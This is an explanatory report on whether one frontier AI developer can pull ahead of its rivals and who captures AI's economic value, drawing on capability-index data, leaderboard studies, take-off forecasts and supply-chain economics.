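# Competition among frontier AI developers: can one pull ahead, and who captures the value?

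## What is the disagreement, and what counts as a lead or as captured value?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models whose general ability is at or near the highest yet reached. In late 2026 the main ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Their best models are close to one another, and the top position changes often. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described how the industry's favourite changed from OpenAI in autumn 2025 to Google and then, by spring 2026, to Anthropic. These companies and their investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Observers therefore argue, often at the same time, about whether one developer will eventually pull well ahead of the others and about who will end up with the money.

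### Two separate claims

People tend to discuss two claims together. One is that a close race means no developer will pull ahead, and the other is that whoever leads keeps the value AI creates. In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI, wrote that rival models were clustering at similar levels and that no single system was likely to end up "capturing all the value". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post. Pairing these points seems to rest on the assumption that a lone leader would take the money.

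The claim about the race is a forecast. Few people dispute that the race is close today, but people disagree about whether this tells us how close it will be once AI systems do most of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research (recursive self-improvement). If the first developer to reach that stage pulls far ahead, the close race a year earlier will not have predicted it. The claim about value concerns bargaining power, and it can be true or false at any stage of the race, including now.

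Either claim can be true without the other:

- The race stays close for good, and whoever is ahead this month still earns little, because customers can move to a nearly equal rival the same afternoon.
- One developer breaks out of a tie, nobody else can do the same work, and it charges almost what the work is worth.

A company can also lead and fail to keep the value. EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had put all its scanner revenue back into staying ahead. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite EMI as evidence against what they call the industry's main bet, that the holder of the most capable model captures the value. One case from medical equipment can't settle the question for AI, but it shows that the claim about value needs its own argument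 and evidence. The relevant evidence includes prices, contracts and profit margins, as distinct from the benchmark scores and release dates that help predict who will lead.

### Who the developers are

Even the short list of three is slightly contested. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) called the frontier a three-lab race in October. In December, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) kept Anthropic and Google but left out OpenAI, because OpenAI has much larger operating losses than Anthropic and cannot yet raise money on the stock market, as Anthropic did in November. Those differences may matter a great deal for who can afford the next generation of models, but a list without OpenAI would be wrong as a description of present ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model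 as the top two on the main index of model ability. Google belongs on the list too, since its best public model came within three points of the top of that index in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Several other companies train their own large models but trail these three. In the United States they include Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok. Microsoft and Amazon work mostly with models that other companies trained. The strongest Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States.

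Several of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, or parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model, and other companies can sell access to it without having trained it. This is already a large business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reported in August, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, that one such seller, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). They also judged two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. An open-weight model a little behind the frontier therefore matters to both claims, because it could catch up with the leading models and because customers could use it as a cheaper substitute.

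### The chain from chips to users

Developers sit in the middle of a longer supply chain. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure such as data centres, data, models, and applications.

Suppose a lawyer pays an application company for a product that checks contracts. Application companies build products for end users on a model, usually one that another company trained. The application company pays the model developer for each request, and the developer pays a cloud company for time on its computers. The cloud company buys chips for its data centres, and most of those chips are designed by Nvidia. Nvidia pays TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture the chips and pays memory makers such as SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC's factories use machines from the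 Dutch company ASML. Investors put in money at every stage and hope to take out more.

Competition differs a lot between layers of the AI supply chain. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, put Nvidia's share of the market for specialised AI chips above 90 percent, and the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing at nearly three quarters. They counted more than 300 models, though only a handful of firms produced the important ones. Their figures date from 2023 and 2024, and the shares have probably changed since.

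Many companies also operate in several layers. Google designs its own chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and puts it into search and phones. Amazon rents out computing power, invested early in Anthropic, and offers OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. Frost and colleagues found that the large listed American AI companies were active in an average of two of the five layers in the early 2000s and are now active in three or four. This makes it harder to tell who gets the money, because when Google's model business needs more computing power, part of what it spends stays inside Google.

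Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, train leading models and sell their own applications but have a limited presence in chips and cloud computing, as Frost and colleagues note. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, the company has committed to its computing suppliers for years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time.

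### Two ways to measure a lead

A lead in time is how many weeks or months a rival needs to reach the leader's current level. A lead in capability is how much better the leader's model is than the rival's at a given moment. The usual measure of both is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale.

A lead can be measured in months or in index points. Epoch AI calculated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and an average of 8 points on the index. OpenAI took more than eight months, from August 2025 to April 2026, to improve by roughly 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The number of months in an 8-point gap therefore depends on how fast models are improving. If every developer began to improve twice as fast, a follower that stayed exactly four months behind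 would see its deficit grow from 8 points to 16.

A developer's lead in capability affects whether customers have a reason to pay extra today, and its lead in time affects how long that reason will last.

An overall score can hide differences between tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored two points above Claude Fable 5.1 on the full index but three points below it on software engineering. A company buying a coding tool would have cared about the software engineering score.

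Published rankings also mostly cover models that outsiders can use, so a company could gain a lead before anyone outside could measure it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic level at about 174 points in late November, but also described an unreleased OpenAI model that scores higher on the company's own measure than anything it sells.

Sales are a separate measure. In the same season as that tie, Pejic put Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to language models at 55 percent, nearly double OpenAI's. Index scores don't explain that gap. Google's share is hard to judge from such figures because it bundles much of its AI into other products.

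### Who keeps what: a 100-dollar example

Suppose a task is worth 100 dollars to a user. A developer charges 20 dollars to do it and spends 15, nearly all of it on computing power. The user is 80 dollars better off, the developer has 5 left, and its suppliers receive 15.

The 15 dollars are the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The user's 80 dollars are consumer surplus, which is what the product is worth to the buyer minus the price. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, here 5 dollars out of 20, or 25 percent. Value capture is the part of a product's value that a given party keeps as income, here 5 percent for the developer.

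Nothing about the task itself fixes this division. As Garicano and Saa-Requejo put it, "willingness to pay is not the price." If a rival forces the price down to 16 dollars, or the lack of any rival lets it rise to 90, the task is still worth 100 and still costs 15 to serve:

| Price | User keeps | Developer keeps | Suppliers receive | Developer's gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | $84 | $1 | $15 | 6% |
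| $20 | $80 | $5 | $15 | 25% |
| $90 | $10 | $75 | $15 | 83% |

An application company between the developer and the user would take its own cut of the price.

The example leaves out the suppliers' own costs, which matter later. Their 15 dollars are revenue, and how much they keep depends on their margins, which can be high. Gambacorta and Shreeti reported gross margins above 70 percent for Nvidia. If all 15 dollars went to a company with a 70 percent gross margin, it would have 10.50 dollars left after its direct costs, more than twice what the developer has.

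The developer's 5 dollars are not yet profit either, because they must cover research, staff and above all training the model, which costs the same whether one person uses it or a billion do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) treat large upfront investments and a low marginal cost of use as typical of digital technology. At 5 dollars a task, a model that cost a billion dollars to train needs 200 million sales to recover that cost, and by then a better one may have replaced it. A company can therefore have a healthy gross margin and still make a large overall loss.

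A different problem with consumer surplus is that nobody's accounts record it. An invoice shows the 20 dollars but not the 100. Estimates of what users gain are therefore much less reliable than figures for what companies earn, even though users get the largest share in this example.

The answers matter for economic power because a few companies may come to set the terms on which everyone else gets AI. Athey and Scott Morton show that a country that imports its AI from a supplier with market power can end up worse off as a whole. The answers also matter for safety because a close race puts any developer that slows down alone at a disadvantage. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, found no formal agreement among developers to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as treating a slowdown as something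 the whole industry would have to do together. A developer far ahead would have more room to be cautious, but no rival would be close enough to check it if it chose not to be.

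## How large are the leads, and how long do they last?

Most estimates of the leads between AI developers rest on the ECI because individual benchmarks don't stay useful for long enough. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get close to full marks and the test can no longer distinguish between them. The index avoids this problem by using models that have taken both old and new tests to link the two.

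### How the index works

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

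A statistical procedure estimates every C, D and α together from models' benchmark scores, using no information about who made a model, when, or with how much computing power. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers helped to write it, though Epoch AI runs the index independently.

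The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. When it launched the index, Epoch AI estimated that a 5-point difference corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. At that rate, an 8-point gap would mean tasks about three times as long. The correspondence was rough even then and may have changed.

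*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of an index point depends on modelling assumptions, much as a 15-point step in IQ need not be the same amount of intelligence at both ends of the scale. This is a fair objection to measuring leads in points, but it matters less for leads measured in months. Working out when a follower reached the leader's old level only requires knowing which model is better, and stretching the scale doesn't change the ranking.

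Two kinds of error matter more for the ranking. Near the top, the 90 percent interval around a score extends about 3 points either way. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index to new data. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in the May 2026 data and 152.6 in the September data, although the model had not changed.

### Who has led, and for how long

GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported in July 2026 that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, had lasted just over three months. By then, the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead had lasted about seven weeks.

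Those figures count models, and a company that replaces its own best model also ends that model's stay. Epoch AI publishes the release date and maker of each record-setting model. Only 9 of the 17 changes on that list were from one company to another. Grouping the models by company gives much longer spells:

| Company with the top score | From | Until | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 50 |
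| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 29 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 31 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 26 |

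From the time GPT-4 lost the top score until June 2026, OpenAI had the highest-scoring released model about 80 percent of the time. The seven-week figure therefore makes the race look more even than it was.

But the typical new leader beat the old one by only about 2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in either score. Only o1-mini and o1, the first models on the list that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, raised the record by more than 4 points. PaLM 2-L, which Google released two months after GPT-4, scored about 115 to GPT-4's 126. Even allowing for the wide error margins on models of that age, GPT-4's lead was much larger than any among the top companies since.

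The pattern continued through the rest of 2026. Claude Fable 5 put Anthropic ahead by less than a point on 9 June, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol in July nor Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 beat it. By 12 September, Epoch AI was reporting new records by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174 points.

That score is high for its date. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, which rises 14 points a year. The line reaches about 168.6 in late November 2026, with a 90 percent range of 165 to 174.7, so a score of 174 is only just inside the range. Progress may have sped up again, or part of the difference may come from refitting. In either case, OpenAI and Anthropic moved up together.

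### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

From January to late May 2026, open-weight models lagged by four months and 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so open models fell slightly further behind. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

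Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so an 8-point gap should correspond to a lag of more than six months, not four. Most of the discrepancy comes from the definition of catching up. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI counted an open model as level with an earlier leader unless the leader was significantly better, so the open model could score a point or two lower and still pass. When it required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months, close to the lag expected from the yearly rate. That rate is also an average, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 18 points, while the frontier moves in steps, one release at a time.

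Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.0, 7.6 points behind the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6. The frontier had passed 151 on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1, so on central scores K2.6 was five months behind. A more lenient test might treat K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro as level. The lag would then be a little over four months, because Gemini 3 Pro stayed on top until 11 December. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 10.7 points but hardly changed the lag in months.

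The gap can shrink just as abruptly. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, which put it about 5 points below Claude Fable 5 and a little over four months behind the frontier. Compared with the late-November score of 174, the same model would be about 17 points behind. Whether China appears to be catching up or falling further behind therefore depends on the date chosen.

The main challenge to these averages comes from a May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. A critic of the close-race view cites the result as evidence of a wider gap. A wide gap for this model would be consistent with the index, where V4 Pro scored 149.2 at its release on 24 April, 12.5 points below GPT-5.5 Pro and more than eight months behind the frontier on central scores. V4 Pro also wasn't the best Chinese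 model, since K2.6 had scored higher four days earlier. DeepSeek's August update scored 155.2, about 7 points behind the leader.

The critic still has a point about the direction of the error. Epoch AI warns that its open-weight figures may understate the gap. One reason is that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them harder to public tests. Developers have not seen a company's own tasks in advance either, so a company choosing a model for those tasks could find the gap larger than the 8-point figure suggests.

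### What users' votes show

The website LM Arena rates models without using fixed tests. Users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses these ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 for 422 models from 59 organisations. It focuses on eight categories, including coding, maths and creative writing. It also uses daily traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models.

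They begin with a theoretical model in which developers divide their investment among several skills. Developer i reaches a level θ in each skill k, and its payoff is

average over rivals j of Σ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − cost of investment

where σ turns a difference in skill into a probability of winning the comparison, and wₖ is the weight of the skill on the leaderboard. If all developers are equally good at turning investment into skill, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same kind of model. Specialisation can arise if their strengths differ enough. In one worked example, two developers each get four times as much from investing in one skill as the other developer does, and each puts everything into its own strong skill. Overall performance can converge even when such differences exist at the start, provided that returns to investment diminish and developers improve most where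 they are furthest behind.

The data broadly fit a mixture of the two. From July 2024 to September 2026, the rating gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent. The gaps to the 20th and 50th fell by 61 and 66 percent. This wasn't just the leading companies flooding the list with variants, since the number of separate developers within 100 rating points of the leader grew 2.4 times. (On the usual chess scale, a 100-point advantage means winning about 64 percent of comparisons.)

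Developers also improved more in categories where they lagged. Each additional 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in its later releases. Yet some relative strengths and weaknesses lasted. After adjusting for each developer's overall level, 29 of 104 developer-category pairs stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and maths, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's fell into a different group.

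Customers seem to have noticed that many models now perform close to the leader. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70 percent of the OpenRouter traffic in the study. The effective number of developers sharing that traffic rose 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter carries only part of all AI use and probably attracts customers who like to switch, so its traffic is weak evidence of how companies with long contracts behave.

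The study has a more serious limitation as evidence on whether one company is pulling ahead. It shows many models getting closer to the leader, but the distance to the tenth or 50th model can shrink while the distance between the top two companies grows. Votes may also not reflect differences on very hard tasks, since a user who can't check a long proof will struggle to tell a correct one from one that only looks correct.

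### Large leads that an average can hide

Saturation makes strong models look closer in capability than they are on any single test. On the ARC-AGI curve above, a model at 165 on the index should score about 98 percent and a model at 174 about 99.8 percent, so a 9-point difference on the index shrinks to about 2 percentage points on the test. The index reduces this problem by adding harder tests. In July, Mantell and Stewart listed 13 newly tracked benchmarks, seven of which fed into the index. Harder tests help the index distinguish the strongest models, but those models' rankings depend heavily on a few recent tests.

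Averaging across fields is a harder problem to fix, because it can hide large leads on individual tests. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was about 4 points above the standard version of GPT-5.5 on the general index, and less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro. Its lead over the standard version was much larger on some individual tests. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported 88 percent for Fable 5 and about 75 for GPT-5.5. On a software engineering test, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported 65.5 percent for Fable 5 and 40.8 for GPT-5.5, with error margins of about 6 points each. The second-placed model on that test was also Anthropic's. Mercor had never recorded a larger jump between consecutive frontier releases.

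Safeguards also complicate these comparisons. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that pass some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in a composite index run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Evaluators using the model through its programming interface got refusals on flagged tasks and had to either count these as failures or send the tasks to Opus. Even so, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model on its index. A few days later, the firm noted that Fable 5 was not available for use.

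Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 to build the cyber score. The general ranking could therefore fail to show even a very large lead in hacking, and one developer seems to have had such a lead in spring 2026.

### Models the public can't use

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. It gave the model only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting vulnerabilities, but found it less clear how much the model helped in practice with discovering them.

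Later figures make a gain in discovery look more likely. Mantell and Stewart reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The count doesn't show how much of the increase came from Mythos's ability and how much from its partners' extra effort to find vulnerabilities, and other AI models may have contributed.

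The seven-month lead over trend and the seven weeks that the median model stays in the lead measure different things. Being seven months ahead of trend means reaching a level that earlier progress would have predicted for about November. The nearest rival may not have needed seven months to get there, since it could also have been ahead of trend, perhaps with a model it had not released.

None of this appeared in the general ranking. An early version of Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general score, and OpenAI held first place throughout April and May. Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that the public could use, arrived in June. If Mythos Preview was already as capable in April as Fable 5 was in June, Anthropic was about 4 points ahead of the best released model for part of April, until GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the 23rd. Anthropic would then have retaken the lead about two months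 before the public record showed it.

Mythos Preview was one of several models not released to the public in 2026. Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos 5 from public release in June, so outsiders could not test it independently. Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's mathematics system, AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased and without a general score. OpenAI's unreleased model of November is another example. Developers can track their unreleased models privately. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes an internal version of the index at Anthropic, which draws on hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones.

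Public scores probably understate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch AI gives this as a second reason why the true gap may exceed 8 points. Among the leading companies, the direction of the error is unknown. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each withhold a model that is two months ahead of their public one, the public ranking gets the order and the gaps about right. But if only one of them has such a model, that company could be well ahead even though the published scores show a tie.

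## Does a close race show that nobody will pull ahead?

In August 2025 David Sacks thought the close race had already proved one forecast wrong. In the post that Marginal Revolution reprinted, he attributed the forecast to "doomers", people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. They had predicted, he wrote, that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. His argument against them goes roughly like this:

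1. In a rapid take-off (a fast jump from about human-level AI to something far beyond it), the leader would pull away and nobody could overtake it.
2. In fact the leading models score about the same on benchmarks, companies keep overtaking one another, and models increasingly specialise in, say, coding or maths, so no model is best at everything.
3. So the forecast was wrong.

Sacks added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He also acknowledged that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended, which could happen without any model improving itself. The economist Tyler Cowen agreed in a Marginal Revolution post titled "David Sacks is correct". Cowen liked GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, but saw it as evidence against the more extreme scenarios, including utopian ones. He found the replies to Sacks's post unconvincing.

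The facts in the second step are mostly correct. However, Sacks counted five American companies competing at the frontier, when only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had held the top ECI score since GPT-4 came out. The point about specialisation is weaker. In Raman and colleagues' later data on users' votes, developers kept some relative strengths but improved fastest where they were furthest behind.

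The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more careful version of the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observed that supposed flywheels, or advantages that reinforce themselves, had done very little to reduce competition. For example, more users give a chatbot company more data, which should improve the product and attract more users. Models can also generate training data for their successors. Patel concluded that something had so far cancelled out any runaway advantage, and guessed that it was staff poaching, rumours or reverse engineering.

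Patel expects the same to happen with continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as an employee does. He accepts that a company that suddenly solved it completely would win outright. But he thinks one company will make a first, partial advance, and its rivals will figure out how the feature works by using it, then copy it and improve on it slightly. He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI agents working as consultants would learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing the others had missed.

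A record of failed flywheels is better evidence that nobody will pull ahead than a snapshot of scores, because each flywheel was a chance for a gap to open. But in every case so far, humans were still doing most of the research, and rivals could study the product. Patel expects that within a decade or two there will be billions of human-like intelligences that can copy themselves and merge what they learn, but he doubts that the first company to develop them will be alone for long.

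### What the forecasters expected before take-off

Sacks's argument works only if the people he was criticising had expected a developer to be pulling away by August 2025. The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with Lifland, Larsen and two other co-authors (2025). It follows two fictional companies, the leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. The table shows how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's progress in algorithms (a multiplier of 3 means three weeks' progress in one week) and where its rivals are.

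| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | Position of the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | not given | 3 to 9 months behind |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Several public models, one of them open-weight, match or beat OpenBrain's older public model |
| Mid-2026 | not given | DeepCent about six months behind |
| January 2027 | 3 | OpenBrain keeps its newest model to itself |
| June and July 2027 | 10 | American rivals release models close to OpenBrain's January one |
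| August 2027 | 25 | DeepCent two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 | not given |

Until the end of 2026, the scenario looks a lot like the race Sacks described. Rivals catch up with OpenBrain's public model, and OpenBrain answers with a better one. The big change comes in 2027, when AI does most of the research.

DeepCent's lag in time also shrinks, from six months to two, partly because China steals one of OpenBrain's models. Yet DeepCent is further behind in algorithmic progress. Its six-month lag at the 2026 multiplier equaled less than one year of ordinary progress, while its two-month lag at a multiplier of 25 equals about four years. The shorter lag in calendar time therefore gives the false impression that the race is getting closer.

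A close race in 2025 therefore does little to settle whether Sacks or these forecasters are right, since both expected one. How much a fact should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it was under one theory than the other. Suppose someone starts out thinking take-off and no take-off are equally likely. If a close race had a 60 percent chance under both theories, seeing one changes nothing. If it had only a 30 percent chance under the take-off theory and still 60 percent under the other, the odds against take-off rise from even to two to one. These numbers are invented, but the second case roughly describes someone who had expected a clear leader early on.

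Kokotajlo and colleagues are somewhere in between, because they did expect a larger lead than the one that appeared. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published early that year by their organisation, the AI Futures Project, puts the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, rather than the three to nine the scenario had predicted. Measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and AI was speeding up research less than they had expected. At that pace, the scenario's take-off would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

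These are real misses, and the one about the lead favours Sacks. But it concerns the size of the lead at the start, and his conclusion was about what happens after AI can improve itself.

The close race does count directly against some forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, expected open models to fade. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates this as his clearest miss, but leaves his forecast of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 undecided.

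Older arguments for a sudden take-off are harder to test this way. In a 2021 debate with fellow AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come before a fast take-off, and compared them to a nuclear pile that has not yet gone critical. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off 0.99 others on average, but at 1.01 it grows until something stops it. Watching the pile at 0.99 therefore gives little warning of what it does at 1.01. Steven Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a sharp take-off in one place, from a kind of AI far more powerful and efficient than today's, so the closeness of today's language models is little evidence for or against his forecast.

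The problem with this defence is that if nothing that happens before the take-off could count against a forecast, nothing that happens before it can support the forecast either. Sacks could then reasonably ask what the forecast's supporters expect to see if they are wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues do offer a measure to check. In their scenario, AI speeds up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026, and they list that speed-up among the measures they will follow. It is a better test of their forecast than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

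In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the wider conclusion that people in Washington were drawing from GPT-5. He argued that the release looked disappointing because of its name, a clumsy launch and OpenAI's decision to keep running costs down. OpenAI had also released several improved models since GPT-4, so people had already seen much of the gain. Although he mentioned Sacks only briefly, one of his points applies directly to Sacks's argument. He complained that officials had begun to use "race" for ordinary competition over sales, when the race he worried about was the one to build AI that matches or exceeds humans in every area. The companies can be level in both races while all of them advance quickly.

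Mowshowitz also conceded that some forecasts of fast progress had failed. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. In *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, Mowshowitz called this definitively false and estimated the true share at closer to 40 percent. The failed forecast is evidence about how quickly AI was improving, and it would have been equally strong evidence if one company had been far ahead of the others.

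### Why the gaps keep closing

The causes of a close race might show whether one developer can pull ahead, even if the closeness alone doesn't. Patel guessed at possible causes and left open which ones mattered. At least five are keeping the race close now, and each would have to continue doing so after AI took over the research.

Staff who change jobs take methods with them. California, where most of the American companies are based, generally doesn't let employers stop people from joining a competitor, and people who sign non-disclosure agreements still remember what works. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that many algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, whereas a model's weights fill a file of several terabytes. In their fictional scenario, researchers go to parties and share houses with people from rival companies.

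Once AI did most of the research, fewer people would understand the newest methods, and a company could more easily restrict access to those methods. A departing researcher's knowledge would also go out of date much sooner. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month by June 2027. At that rate, a researcher who took three months to change jobs would arrive with methods about three years out of date at today's pace of progress.

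Published research has worked in a similar way. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and Google's competitors built on it. The leading companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture and cited competition as one reason. Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, publish much more. But OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers too, so this openness probably helps the followers keep up with one another more than it helps them catch the leader.

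Distillation copies some of a model's ability without access to its weights or its makers. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, collects the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to produce them. For each question x and teacher's answer y, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

−log p(y | x, θ)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. Reducing this quantity makes the answer more likely. The teacher's developer may have paid for a huge number of failed attempts before its model learned to solve a type of problem. The student's developer gets worked solutions for the price of the requests.

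Distillation works best when the teacher model's reasoning is visible, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, hides their full reasoning to make this harder. Developers can also look for suspicious accounts and close them. Even if these defences fail, the student can only imitate a model it has access to, so distillation alone can bring a follower close to the leader's latest release but not past it.

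The leader can use the same technique on its own models. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain lets a model think for much longer than usual, or runs many copies and keeps the best answers, and then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly. It repeats this with the improved model. OpenBrain can learn from its best unreleased system, while its rivals can learn only from the OpenBrain models on sale.

Shared suppliers also keep the companies close together. Most developers depend on Nvidia's chips or TSMC's factories, so a better generation of chips helps nearly all of them, though not equally. In August 2025 Mowshowitz blamed the delay of DeepSeek's next big model on the Chinese government, which had made the company use Huawei's chips instead. DeepSeek V4 didn't come out until April 2026, and it was more than eight months behind the frontier. Governments could also widen the gap on purpose. In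 *AI 2027*, the White House considers a plan to seize the data centres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. Such a decision can end a close race even if technical progress doesn't.

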